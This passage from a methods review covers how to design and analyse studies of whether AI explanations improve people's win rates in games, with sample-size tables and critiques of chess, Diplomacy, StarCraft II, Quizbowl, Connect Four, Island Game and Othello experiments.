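A pre-test lets the analysis account for some of the differences between players, so the study needs fewer people. *Cluster randomized trials utilizing primary care electronic health records* gives 1 − r² as the factor by which to multiply the sample size in trials with a baseline measurement. In a game study, r is the correlation between players' pre-test and later win rates.

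If skill stays stable, r² is the reliability of the pre-test times the reliability of the later games. The Spearman-Brown formula gives reliabilities of 0.43 for three pre-test games and 0.82 for 18 later games, so r² is 0.35 and the study needs 35% fewer people.

| Later games per person | Design effect | People per group, no pre-test | With a 3-game pre-test | With a 10-game pre-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
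| 6 | 2.0 | 131 | 98 | 75 |
| 18 | 4.4 | 96 | 63 | 40 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 85 | 52 | 29 |
| No limit | – | 79 | 45 | 23 |

Adding ten pre-test games reduces the number of participants needed by more than adding 32 games at the end. The pre-test lowers even the minimum number of participants in the last row, because it lets the analysis adjust for differences between players, which extra games at the end can't do.

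These savings are the best case, because later results will match the pre-test less closely if some people learn much faster than others. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials*, which studied patients' ratings of their own health, found that most correlations between baseline and follow-up were between 0.4 and 0.6. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the number of people needed from 96 to 72.

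If Das and Chernova had used each person's first three games as a pre-test and the other 15 as the outcome, the detectable difference would have fallen from 25 points to about 21.

### A model for single games

The usual analysis is a mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts the result of each game. "Logistic" means it models the log odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of winning. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and 60% has log odds of about 0.4. "Mixed-effects" means it combines coefficients that apply to everyone with adjustments for particular players and positions.

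log odds of a win = a + b₁ × group + b₂ × pre-test + b₃ × episode + b₄ × group × episode + player + position

Group is 1 for people who saw explanations and 0 for the comparison group. Pre-test is a person's number of pre-test wins minus the average, and episode is the game's position in the series, counted from the middle. The values in the table are invented.

| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
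| a | 0 | A typical player without explanations wins 50% of games halfway through the series. |
| b₁ (group) | 0.4 | The advantage of the explanation group halfway through. |
| b₂ (pre-test) | 0.3 | The difference that goes with each extra pre-test win. |
| b₃ (episode) | 0.03 | How much the comparison group improves with each game. |
| b₄ (group × episode) | 0.02 | How much faster than that the explanation group improves. |
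| Player | Varies | How much better or worse this person does than others with the same group and pre-test. |
| Position | Varies | How much easier or harder this starting position is than the average one. |

The player term keeps the model from treating 18 games as 18 people. Leaving it out brings back the original mistake.

Converting b₁ into percentage points requires a starting win rate, because b₁ adds 0.4 to the log odds of winning. A player who starts at 50% rises to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%, while a player who starts at 10% rises only to about 14%. If a paper reports only b₁, readers can't tell how many percentage points players gained.

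The 10-point gain applies only to a typical player. Strong and weak players gain less, and if players differ as much as in the running example, the average gain is about 8 points. The fairest summary is the average difference between the win rates the model predicts for each person with and without explanations.

Counting episodes from the middle of the series matters because b₄ makes the explanation group's advantage change from game to game. With these values, the advantage grows from 0.23 in the first of 18 games to 0.57 in the last. If the first game were counted as zero, b₁ would be 0.23, and a reader could mistake it for the overall effect.

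If everyone plays the same boards in the same order, as in Das and Chernova's study, b₃ means little because it mixes players' improvement with differences in difficulty between boards.

This model allows only two results, so researchers also have to decide how to handle draws. They can count a draw as "not a win" or use an ordered version of the model with three results.

Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend mixed-effects models for repeated measurements but caution that they are easy to misuse. A simpler analysis, which is hard to get wrong, is to calculate one win rate per person and compare the groups with an ordinary regression that includes the pre-test. If everyone plays the same number of games, this loses little compared with a mixed-effects model. It also works when draws count as half points.

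### Four mistakes in the analysis

With a design effect of 4.4, testing games as if they were independent will produce a "significant" difference about 35% of the time, instead of 5%, when the explanations do nothing.

Ray and colleagues compared win rates with and without explanations in the first version of ExAG, the image-guessing game in which players chose whether to buy explanations. The difference had a p-value of 0.019, meaning that a gap this large would turn up about 2% of the time by chance. Their test treated all 206 games as independent, although about 60 people in six teams had played them. A p-value of 0.019 corresponds to a difference of 2.35 standard errors. A design effect of 2 would make the standard error √2 times as large, so the difference would shrink to 1.66 standard errors and p would rise to about 0.10.

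The paper doesn't give enough information to work out the true design effect. But each team played about 34 games, so if teammates shared tactics, a correlation of only 0.03 within teams would produce a design effect of 2. The formula is approximate here because it assumes each team played entirely with explanations or entirely without. If teams did some of both, part of the effect of team skill would cancel out. Still, the evidence against chance is weaker than the published figure suggests.

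A significant result for one kind of explanation and a non-significant result for another do not show that the first works better. Suppose one kind raises the win rate by 12 points over no help and another raises it by 8, each with a standard error of 5. The first result is significant (p = 0.02) and the second is not (p = 0.11), but the difference between them is 4 points, also with a standard error of 5, which is not significant (p = 0.42).

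Das and Chernova came close to this mistake. Players who saw RGA+ explanations, which included facts from chess experts, did significantly better than players without help, while those who saw plain RGA explanations did not. The researchers took this as support for adding the expert facts, although their direct comparison of RGA+ with RGA showed no significant difference.

Making many comparisons without a correction raises the chance of a false positive. Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons. If none of the groups truly differ, six uncorrected tests at the 5% level have about a 20% chance of producing at least one significant result. *Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research* lists the standard corrections: Dunnett's test for comparing several groups with one control, Tukey's test for comparing every pair, and Bonferroni's adjustment, which divides the 5% threshold by the number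 of tests.

Das and Chernova used Tukey's test to compare win rates. This test protects against false positives, but under the assumptions of the running example it raises the smallest detectable difference from 25 points to about 31. They also ran 18 tests on players' ratings of their own progress, six on each of three days, and mention no correction for multiple tests. Ten were significant. Bonferroni's adjustment would lower the threshold to 0.05/18, or about 0.003. Four of the ten results would still be significant, since their reported p-values are 0.001 or less, but the other six might not be.

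Planning fewer comparisons reduces the number of participants a study needs. A study with two main comparisons, explanations against no help and explanations against recommendations alone, can test each at the 2.5% significance level. That takes about 117 people per group, instead of the 96 needed at 5%.

Dropping people who ignored the explanations can make useless explanations look helpful. Suppose 100 people play with explanations and 100 play without them, and the explanations have no effect. In each group, 60 people are patient and win 60% of their games, and 40 are impatient and win 35%, so both groups win 50% overall. The impatient people in the explanation group don't read the explanations, so the researcher removes them, and that group's win rate rises to 60%. The other group's impatient players had no explanations to ignore, so they stay and its win rate remains 50%. The researcher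 then reports a 10-point benefit that comes only from removing the weaker players from one group.

If the analysis includes everyone, even people who didn't read the explanations, it measures the effect of offering explanations rather than reading them. If 60% of people read them and gain 10 percentage points, and the rest gain nothing, offering explanations raises the average win rate by 6 points. Detecting a 6-point gain takes about 267 people per group, so it helps to check in the pilot whether people read them.

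### Reporting that nothing was found

A result of "no significant difference" can come from a very informative study or a nearly useless one. Suppose the explanation group wins 52% of its games and the comparison group wins 50%. With 96 people per group and 18 games each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to +9 percentage points. With 15 people per group, it runs from −16 to +20.

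The larger study is good evidence against a benefit of 10 points, though a benefit of 5 is still possible. The smaller study's results are compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm. Das and Chernova found that RGA explanations did not significantly beat highlighted moves, but their groups were also so small that the study could have missed a large effect.

A paper with a null result should give the confidence interval for the effect on win rate in percentage points and compare it with the smallest benefit that would matter in practice. The researchers have to choose that benefit before they see the data. Otherwise they can pick a number just outside the interval and claim to have ruled it out.

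### Games with a lot of luck

In poker, luck can hide differences in skill for tens of thousands of hands. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands of two-player Texas hold 'em against a program named Claudico. They won by a margin that poker players consider huge. The result was still significant only at the 90% level, not at 95%, even though the organisers had tried to reduce the effect of luck by using duplicate deals (Ganzfried, 2015, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*).

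Every deal is played twice, with the two sides' cards swapped. In Ganzfried's example, one professional holds a pair of aces against the computer's kings and wins $5,000. In another room, the professional's partner holds the kings against the computer's aces and loses $10,000. The first result alone suggests that the human played better. But across both rooms the two sides held the same cards and the humans lost $5,000 overall, so the computer did better.

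*Game Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which language models play each other, uses the same method for poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues have each pair of models play sequences of 100 hands twice, with the seats and cards swapped the second time. The models can adapt to earlier hands in a sequence, so the hands within it aren't independent. The researchers therefore calculate margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole sequences rather than single hands. A study with people can do the same by resampling whole players.

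One person can't play both sides of a deal, because they would remember the cards. In a study of explanations, the two partners who share a deal should be in the same group, or the luckier cards will favour one group on every deal. A simpler method is to give one person in each group the same cards in the same seat. The position term in the regression then becomes a term for the deal. *Seeding for Success* (2025) tested several tabletop games and found that replaying deals with the seats swapped nearly halved the margin of error in poker but made little difference in the others.

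Duplicate deals don't remove all the luck, because the two plays of a hand soon diverge. Another approach is to estimate each player's luck and subtract it. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues worked on this problem in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, for games where the odds of each card are known but the players' strategies are not.

Here is the basic correction with invented numbers. Before a card is dealt, half the possible cards would leave the player 10 chips ahead on average and the other half would leave them 6 behind, so their expected result is 2 chips ahead. A good card comes, and the player finishes the hand 13 chips up. The luck of that card was worth 10 − 2 = 8 chips, so the corrected score is 13 − 8 = 5. After a bad card, the correction would add 8 chips instead. The corrections average zero over all possible cards, so they reduce the noise without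 favouring anyone.

AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool" (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), goes further by using the fact that researchers often know one player's complete strategy, usually the program's.

1. It corrects for the cards, as above.
2. It corrects for the program's own random choices in the same way. A good poker program sometimes bluffs and sometimes doesn't, and a person may be lucky or unlucky in which they meet.
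3. It replaces the result against the program's actual hidden cards with an average over all the cards the program could have held, giving more weight to cards with which it would have been likelier to play the same way. The person couldn't see those cards, so they would have acted the same.

The method needs an estimate of how good each situation is. A poor estimate removes less of the effect of luck, but Burch and colleagues proved that it doesn't bias the result.

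In 44,852 games between the program DeepStack and 33 professionals, the AIVAT correction for luck reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so a study would need only about 1/44 as many games for the same precision. One player, Dmitry Lesnoy, finished slightly ahead of DeepStack in chips but was clearly behind after the correction. In a separate series of 28 matches, each played until one side ran out of chips, DeepStack won 14 and lost 14. Its plain win rate was 50%, give or take 20 points, and the corrected estimate was 59%, give or take about 2 points.

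AIVAT may reduce noise less when the players are novices. In a simplified form of poker, it removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when two copies of a near-perfect program played each other, but 75% when one side called or raised at random. AIVAT's estimates of how much each situation was worth assumed good play, and beginners don't always play well.

The proof also assumes that researchers choose the estimates without looking at the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, deliberately broke this rule with 10,000 hands from an earlier poker experiment. By adjusting the estimates afterward, they could get tiny p-values showing that each of the 14 players was a winner, and equally tiny ones showing that each was a loser.

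Correcting for luck does not change how much people differ in skill. If AIVAT removed half of the variation between one person's games in the running example, a study with six games per person would need 105 people per group instead of 131. The minimum of 79 would not change, and only a pre-test or some other measure of skill would lower it.

### A preregistration checklist

To preregister a study is to publish a dated plan before collecting the data. The plan stops researchers from choosing, even without meaning to, the analysis that gives the most pleasing answer. For a win-rate study, it should contain:

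- the main comparison, the games that count towards it, and the rule for draws and unfinished games
- the smallest difference that would matter, in percentage points
- the assumed ρ and baseline win rate, and the resulting number of people and of games per person
- when recruitment stops, since checking the results as they arrive and stopping at the first significant one produces false alarms
- the full regression formula, including how to count episodes, and a simpler analysis to use if the model can't be fitted
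- every other planned comparison and the correction for making several
- the reasons for excluding anyone, all based on information from before assignment, and the treatment of people who drop out
- for games of chance, the deals each group will play and the exact estimates behind any correction for luck

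## Help while the explanation is available

Most of the experiments in this section had between 12 and 60 participants, far fewer than the sample-size calculations require. People could use the help while they played, but only two of the experiments counted wins against an AI opponent. The others measured an engine's evaluation, territory, leftover fuel or correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence about win rates.

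### Chess descriptions below the board

Cui and colleagues gave 30 university students 30 puzzles from a children's chess book. Each student attempted ten puzzles with no explanation, ten with the book's explanation and ten with an explanation that the language model o3 wrote from an engine's analysis. The researchers rotated the three blocks of puzzles, so every puzzle appeared in all three conditions. The explanation stayed below the board until the puzzle ended.

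Students entered moves in a fixed set of positions instead of playing a live opponent, and the researchers scored the same answers in two ways. One followed only the main line, in which the opponent always makes the engine's top-ranked reply. The other, the tree-expanded test, included up to three opponent replies at each turn. The scores are win probabilities calculated from Stockfish's evaluations.

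| Description | Main line only | Worst of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Written by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| From the book | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

On the main line, o3's descriptions closed 56% of the gap between unaided and perfect play, and the book's descriptions closed 45%. With three replies, o3's closed 27% and the book's closed 33%.

The benefit of having a description is probably real. Students' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Students given either kind of description outscored those given none by more than two standard errors under either scoring method. But the two kinds differ by less than one standard error, so the change in their order could be due to chance.

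The reversal, if real, is surprising because the researchers gave o3 three replies to cover at each of the opponent's turns, while the book's explanations were usually much shorter. Yet students' scores fell by 0.091 with o3's text and by only 0.042 with the book's when the extra replies were considered.

One possible reason is that people follow the first line of a long description and lose track of the rest. o3's descriptions do seem to have contained the information they needed, because o3 itself scored higher with them than with the book's, even with three replies (0.619 against 0.588). The book's explanations may also have given students an idea they could reuse. A student who knows that a move is meant to attack the king and queen at once may be able to answer a reply that the text never mentions. Mistakes in o3's text may also have confused people, and one participant noticed some.

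Twenty-five students reported a rating from the site Chess.com, which allowed the researchers to divide them into three bands.

| Rating | Scoring | No description | o3's | Book's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 or below | Main line | 0.415 | 0.556 | 0.528 |
| 800 or below | Three replies | 0.396 | 0.453 | 0.494 |
| 801–1300 | Main line | 0.459 | 0.641 | 0.584 |
| 801–1300 | Three replies | 0.457 | 0.550 | 0.558 |
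| 1301–2000 | Main line | 0.569 | 0.657 | 0.663 |
| 1301–2000 | Three replies | 0.553 | 0.581 | 0.622 |

The middle band gained the most from o3's descriptions. The strongest players gained the least, but they had the least room to improve. With three replies, the weakest players did worse with either description than the strongest did without one. The bands averaged about eight people each, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

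### How much of the benefit comes from the moves

The main doubt about these results is that students could have entered the listed moves without reading any of the reasons. Both kinds of description contain the moves, and no group saw the moves alone.

As the player, o3 did slightly better with the engine's bare list of moves than with its own description of them. People may find prose easier to use than a list, but this result is no evidence that the reasons helped.

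*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested the same problem on 200 endgame puzzles. The move a language model had chosen was easy to recover from its full explanation. After Parfenova removed explicit hints about the move, the explanation added little to what the board alone revealed. Plausible explanations taken from other puzzles made the correct move less likely. The readers were programs, and people may get more from reasons than programs do, but the test supports the concern that irrelevant text in a comparison group can do harm.

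The chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues better isolated the effect of the explanations, because every participant got the recommended moves. But the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and tested participants after the help had ended.

A move can have a large effect on win rates even without an explanation. In the hand-picked positions used by Narayanan and colleagues, the weakest players won far more often after a move suited to their level than after the move Stockfish rated best. The move had already been played when they took over, so they couldn't ignore it. They then finished the game against a program trained to imitate people of similar strength.

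This result also gives a reason to doubt the usual assumption that an explanation is good if it gets people to follow the engine. Stockfish's best move may require an exact follow-up that a novice can't find, so a persuasive reason for playing it could lower the novice's win rate. In simulated full games, suggestions suited to the player worked better than Stockfish's for players rated 800, even when the program made up to half of their moves. For players rated 2400, they worked better only when the program made no more than about 5% of the moves.

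### Advice in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. They compete for supply centres, spaces on the map that count as points. CICERO, a program Meta released in 2022, can choose moves and negotiate in writing.

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues turned CICERO into an adviser called PHOLUS, which showed people the moves and messages CICERO would have chosen in their place. Forty-one people took part in 12 games. Each game had two to five human players, and CICERO played the other seats, so people faced both human opponents and the program advising them. CICERO won eight of the 12 games.

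Every turn, the researchers randomly gave each person move advice, message advice, both or neither. They then used a regression to relate the advice to the number of supply centres gained or lost that turn. Move advice had a small positive coefficient, and both kinds together had the largest. Message advice alone had a negative coefficient, as did no advice, at about −0.05 centres per turn. Over an 18-turn game, 0.05 centres per turn adds up to about one centre, and a player needs 18 centres to win.

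Novices, who had never played before, accepted far more of the advice than experienced players did.

| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Experienced players | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Acceptance rates understate the influence of the advice because players often reworded a suggested message before sending it. They can also overstate it, because some accepted moves were probably ones the novice had already planned. Players entered provisional moves at the start of each turn, and PHOLUS took these into account. About 80% of novices' provisional moves already matched the advice, and the match fell by about ten percentage points by the end of the turn.

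Gu and colleagues conclude that advice lets novices compete with experienced players. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, one novice was eliminated, and in the other four games novices finished with more centres than they started with. But no group of novices played whole games without advice. The regression also doesn't establish that novices gained more from advice than experienced players did, because the terms the researchers list include one for experience and one for advice, but none for the combination of the two.

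Changing the advice every turn can also make it look less useful than it is, because a plan suggested on one turn can produce gains on the next, when the player may have no advice. Message advice is especially hard to judge this way, since an alliance may take several turns to help the player.

PHOLUS gave no reasons, so the experiment measured the effect of recommendations. Players complained that the move advice was short-sighted in complex situations and that it sometimes recommended attacking a country they wanted as an ally. Reasons might have helped in those cases.

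### An assistant that also carries out orders

In *Adaptive Command*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured win rates directly in StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. Twelve people each played six games against the game's built-in AI on its "Very Hard" setting. They had a language-model assistant in three of those games, which came first for some players and last for others.

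| | Games won without the assistant | Games won with it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 novices | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 intermediate players | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 4 experts | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The experts already had a perfect record, so they could not improve. The intermediate players won two more games. The novices won five games, and just two of the four novices could have won all five.

The bigger problem for judging the explanations is that the assistant also helped play the game. People discussed strategy with it by voice, and when they approved a plan, a separate program issued commands to carry it out. A StarCraft II novice may know what to build but be too slow to build it, so the wins could have come from the automated commands. The experiment had no group that got only the commands or only the discussion.

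### Hints about who gives way

*Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (2019) is still useful because it varied the difficulty of the decision and kept the rest of the game the same. Each of the 35 players crossed a grid that eight automated agents were also crossing. A sheet of paper listed the rules for who had to give way. Four of the agents always had priority over the player.

Players began with 50 units of fuel and tried to finish with as much as possible. They lost one unit for each turn, five for each collision, and one for every ten seconds that passed. The agents followed the rules perfectly and did not try to beat anyone, so the game was more a contest over space than an adversarial one.

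The easy version had two rules, the medium version four and the hard version nine. Each person played one version twice, once with hints and once without. The hints improved scores more in the hard version than in the easy one (p = 0.0004) or the medium one (p = 0.015). The pattern for collisions was similar.

In the easy version, people finished with less fuel when they had hints (p = 0.03), probably because reading a hint took longer than applying two simple rules, and the extra time used up fuel. In the hard version, they finished with more fuel when they had hints (p = 0.019). Both tests were one-sided. The two-sided p-values would be about 0.06 and 0.04, so the evidence that hints did harm in the easy version is weak.

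The players' comments fit the scores. Six of the 11 people in the easy version said the hints weren't useful, while nine of the 12 in the hard version said they mainly relied on the hints. However, each hint included the rule that determined who had priority, so it also revealed the right decision. A light that turned green when the player could go might have helped just as much.

The researchers alternated which round came first. This removes most of the effect of practice, but 11 people can't be split evenly. Suppose six people had hints in the second round and five had them in the first, and practice improved second-round results by ten units of fuel. The hints would then look better than they were by (6 × 10 − 5 × 10)/11, or about 0.9 units.

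Alternating the order of the rounds doesn't remove lasting effects, such as learning from the hints how the nine rules fit together. The researchers checked whether the order affected people's questionnaire answers and found no significant difference. They don't report checking whether it affected fuel, collisions or time.

### Quizbowl with a computer teammate

Quizbowl is a trivia contest in which players hear a question one word at a time and can interrupt to answer. The clues get easier as the question goes on. Players earn ten points for a correct answer and lose five for interrupting with a wrong one.

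In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave players a computer teammate that suggested answers. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the teammate was a text-search program, much weaker than current language models. The analysis covered 30 experts, who answered 1,983 questions while competing against other people, and 30 novices, who answered 600 with no opponent.

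For each question, the researchers randomly turned three displays on or off:

- a list of the computer's top ten guesses, with scores
- highlighting on the words in the question that had led to the top guess
- evidence, meaning passages from the documents that supported the top guess

Highlighting helped experts most, and evidence helped novices most. Experts gained more from seeing both together, but novices didn't. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts know when they can afford to look away from the question. On one question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts with evidence answered correctly before the halfway point. No expert without evidence answered correctly until 72% of the question had appeared.

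Novices became too bold with the displays on. Without help, they interrupted much later than experts, but the displays led them to interrupt at about the same point and be wrong more often. Experts were better at ignoring bad suggestions, though they sometimes rejected good ones. Three of them rejected the correct answer, Copernicus, when the evidence contained a confusing "not".

The design comes closer than the others to separating the effect of an answer from the effect of the reasons for it. The list of guesses showed answers with no supporting text, while the evidence panel showed the top guess with passages supporting it. If novices did better with evidence than with guesses alone, the passages may have helped them judge the answer or just made it more convincing.

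But the regression, which predicts whether an answer was correct, controls for how early the player interrupted. The displays affected that timing, so the coefficients leave out any harm the displays did by leading players to interrupt too soon. Comparing average points per question with and without each display would include that harm.

In a later study of the same game, *Learning to Explain Selectively* (2022), Feng and Boyd-Graber used a program that chose which explanation to show for each decision and learned from the results. The program improved the performance of both experts and paid online workers.

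Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran Quizbowl tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. For each game, each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 and played another team of people and AIs. In one part of the game, the people first agreed on an answer by themselves. They then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and gave a final answer.

The teams' share of correct answers rose from 42.8% for their first answers to 81.7% for their final ones. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4%, and always picking the right one when either was correct would have given 77.6%. The teams therefore did better than they could have by copying an AI, however well they chose. But the first answers earned no points, and the teams had more time to talk before the final ones, so some of the rise may not be due to the AIs.

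Explanations seem to have played a small part. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. The reason was agreement with or between the AIs in 54.8% of cases, the players' own knowledge in 35.0% and an explanation in 4.4%. People may not say everything that influences them, though, and teams corrected more wrong answers when explanations cited specific clues. Every team saw explanations, so the tournaments can't show how well people would have done with the AIs' answers alone.

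### Why none of these results shows learning

In most of these experiments, the help gave people the answer or made it easy to work out, so better results may come from copying. A test of learning needs a comparison group and later play without help, as in the Othello study by Li and colleagues.

Some of the experiments included play without help after play with it, but their designs can't answer the question. In the chess study, only one group of students solved any given block of puzzles without a description, so their results can't be compared with those of students who solved the same block unaided after a different history of help. A difference between blocks could therefore come from the puzzles.

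In the collision game, about half the players played the first round with hints and the second without. If they did better without hints than people who began that way, they might have learned from the hints or just from playing an extra round. A third group that played both rounds without hints would have distinguished these two possibilities. In Diplomacy, players' access to advice changed so often that nearly every turn without advice could have followed a turn with it.

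In the 2026 tournaments, Quizbowl teams got better at choosing between their two AIs when the AIs disagreed. The share of these cases in which they picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. This may be real learning, although the questions also changed from round to round. Even if so, the teams learned which AI to trust, which would not help them in a game without one.

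## What remains after the explanation is removed

The main result of Das and Chernova's chess experiment is a win rate in games people played without help. No board appeared twice, so people couldn't win these games by remembering a move that the program had highlighted earlier.

### Chess explanations that mentioned checkmate

Each of the four groups had 15 people. One group got no help, one saw only highlighted moves, and the other two saw highlighted moves with either RGA or RGA+ explanations. Only RGA+ explanations could mention captures, checks and checkmates.

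| Comparison | Win rate | Average rank of moves |
|---|---|---|
| RGA+ and no help | RGA+ better | RGA+ better |
| RGA+ and highlighted moves | RGA+ better | No significant difference |
| RGA+ and RGA | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| RGA and no help | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| RGA and highlighted moves | No significant difference | No significant difference |
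| Highlighted moves and no help | No significant difference | No significant difference |

RGA+ led to more wins than highlighted moves did, but not to better moves on average. Both results can be true because spotting a checkmate affects only one or two moves in a six-move game, but those moves decide who wins.

Participants saw only about 18 explanations a day, 54 in all. They played half of the first day's test games before seeing any, which may be why the groups' results diverged only on later days.

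The paper charts the win rates but doesn't give the percentages. With 15 people per group and the spread of skill assumed in the sample-size calculations above, a difference has to reach about 24 percentage points to be significant under Tukey's test. The two significant differences were therefore probably large, though in a study this small they probably overstate the true effects. Excluding players who won every game adds further uncertainty.

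The most serious doubt is whether players needed more than the information about checkmate. Every board had a forced win in fewer than five moves, so the most useful habit was to look for checks and mates. RGA+ explanations drew attention to them, whereas an RGA explanation might mention the number of legal moves or an undefended piece. A short label beside the highlighted move, such as "mate in two", might have taught the same habit without further reasoning, but no group saw such labels.

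Even if people learned only to look for a forced mate, they learned something they could use on boards they had never seen. But most positions in a full game of chess contain no forced mate, so the benefit might not carry over to them.

Das and Chernova's data support the claim that highlighted moves with RGA+ explanations taught people more about short endgames than highlighted moves alone. This is narrower than their conclusion that explanations improve play when they cover the game completely enough. They suspect that a longer study would also have found a difference between RGA+ and RGA.

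Participants' ratings of their own progress were a poor guide to their win rates. On the first day, the RGA+ group rated its progress higher than the group without help did (p ≤ 0.001), although their win rates did not yet differ significantly. On the second and third days, it also rated its progress higher than the RGA group did, again without a significant difference in win rates.

### Connect Four with reasons, values or moves

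Das and colleagues more clearly separated the effect of seeing an expert's moves from the effect of reading the reasons for them. Their 75 participants played three scored games of Connect Four, watched an expert program play three games, and then played three more scored games. Nobody had help while playing, and the five groups differed only in what they read while they watched.

| What people read | Average change in score per move | Standard deviation |
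|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| The move | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| The move and its value | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| The move and the correct reason | +0.26 | 0.32 |
| The move and the reason State2Explanation chose | +0.22 | 0.19 |

Both groups that read reasons improved, and the other three did not. The group that read State2Explanation's reasons improved significantly more than each of those three. Its advantage over the group that read nothing was 0.25 points per move. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.41.

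These results are good evidence that watching an expert's moves was not enough to change how novices played, at least after three games. They are weaker evidence that reading the reasons made anyone better at Connect Four, because the score rewards the same things the reasons describe. Records of the games could resolve much of this doubt, without new participants, by showing whether people who read reasons won more often or overlooked fewer threats.

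The study took about 20 minutes, and the final games came straight after the explanations. It therefore can't show whether the improvement would have lasted until the next day.

The same paper describes a second experiment, with 105 people and the game Lunar Lander, in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft and has no opponent. Players must decide quickly, and a single explanation could list four or more reasons for firing an engine. People who read these full explanations did no better than people who read none (average changes of −0.04 and −0.05).

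The researchers then shortened the text by dropping reasons that weren't urgent and combining repeated actions into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps. With both changes, the average score rose by 0.16, significantly more than with no explanation or with the full explanations.

The Lunar Lander result is relevant to the doubt about Connect Four because the Lunar Lander explanations also named things that earned points, yet the full versions didn't raise scores. Naming what earns points is therefore not always enough to produce a gain. The comparison is imperfect because landing a spacecraft also takes good timing, so a player can know what to do and still fail to do it.

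### When learned rules helped and when they harmed

Too much explanation can make people play worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that the same set of machine-learned rules helped people in some positions and harmed their play in others.

The researchers disguised tic-tac-toe as the Island Game, so that people couldn't rely on experience. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory holds one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each winning set matches a line in tic-tac-toe, but the layout hides this.

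A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned them into English sentences and marked-up pictures. The rules depend on pairs, which are two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free.

- **To win in two moves:** take a territory that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- **To win in three moves:** take a territory that gives you one pair, which your opponent has to block. After the block, you must be able to use the two-move rule.

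The test used fixed positions instead of full games. People chose a move in 15 positions before training and in 15 rotated or flipped versions afterwards. In each group of 15, five positions allowed a win in one move, five in two and five in three.

During training, everyone chose between two moves in each of nine positions and then found out which was right. One group also saw why the right move worked and how the wrong one failed. The comparison group therefore got the answers without the reasons, as a recommendation-only group would.

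Ninety online workers took part. The researchers analysed 58 of them, 29 per group, whose starting scores were close to the average. This selection used only scores from before the training, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but the results apply to people of roughly average ability.

| Position | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No significant effect |
| Win in two moves | Better choices (p = 0.028) |
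| Win in three moves | Worse choices (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". An explanation has to be short enough for people to absorb, and following it has to take less mental effort than solving the problem directly.

The rule for winning in one move is to make the winning move, which saves no effort. The two-move rule is short, and counting pairs saves people from imagining every reply. The three-move rule has four conditions about pairs. The researchers think people learned only part of it and so chose worse moves than they would have found on their own.

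Written answers partly fit this account. Some participants described the strategies behind their moves, and nobody fully described how to win in three moves. But few online workers could describe the two-move strategy either. Two of 37 answers from people who had seen explanations described it well, compared with one of 33 from people who hadn't. If the explanations helped with these positions, most people who benefited couldn't describe the rule.

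The account is also partly based on the results it is meant to explain. Ai and colleagues used answers from the same experiments to estimate how many rules people could absorb, then used that limit to explain the harm. They also counted the lack of a significant benefit in one-move positions as support for the theory, although a small study can easily miss a benefit. A stronger study would set the limit before testing it on a new game.

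The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for help. With one test for each of the three kinds of position, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to about 0.017. The harmful effect is significant at that threshold, but the helpful one is not.

Experiments with other groups add little evidence. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, explanations had no consistent effect on university students, German middle-school pupils or online workers. The researchers suggest that the adults knew the game too well and that the pupils had too much to take in. A student experiment with the Island Game had only nine people left for the main analysis, seven with explanations and two without.

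### A coach whose benefit disappeared

The largest comparison of assisted and unassisted play comes from the Othello study by Li and colleagues. In the first puzzle, the 111 people with an AI coach averaged 27.26 discs and the 100 without one averaged 21.52, both below the 32 discs of an even split. In the two later puzzles, which everyone played alone, people who had used the coach averaged only 0.25 more discs per game than those who had not (95% interval −0.58 to +1.09).

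This null result is informative because even the top of the interval is only about a fifth of the 5.7-disc advantage people had while the coach was available. That is good evidence that most of the advantage disappeared once the coach was removed. The study can't exclude a gain or loss of half a disc, but an effect that small would rarely decide a game.

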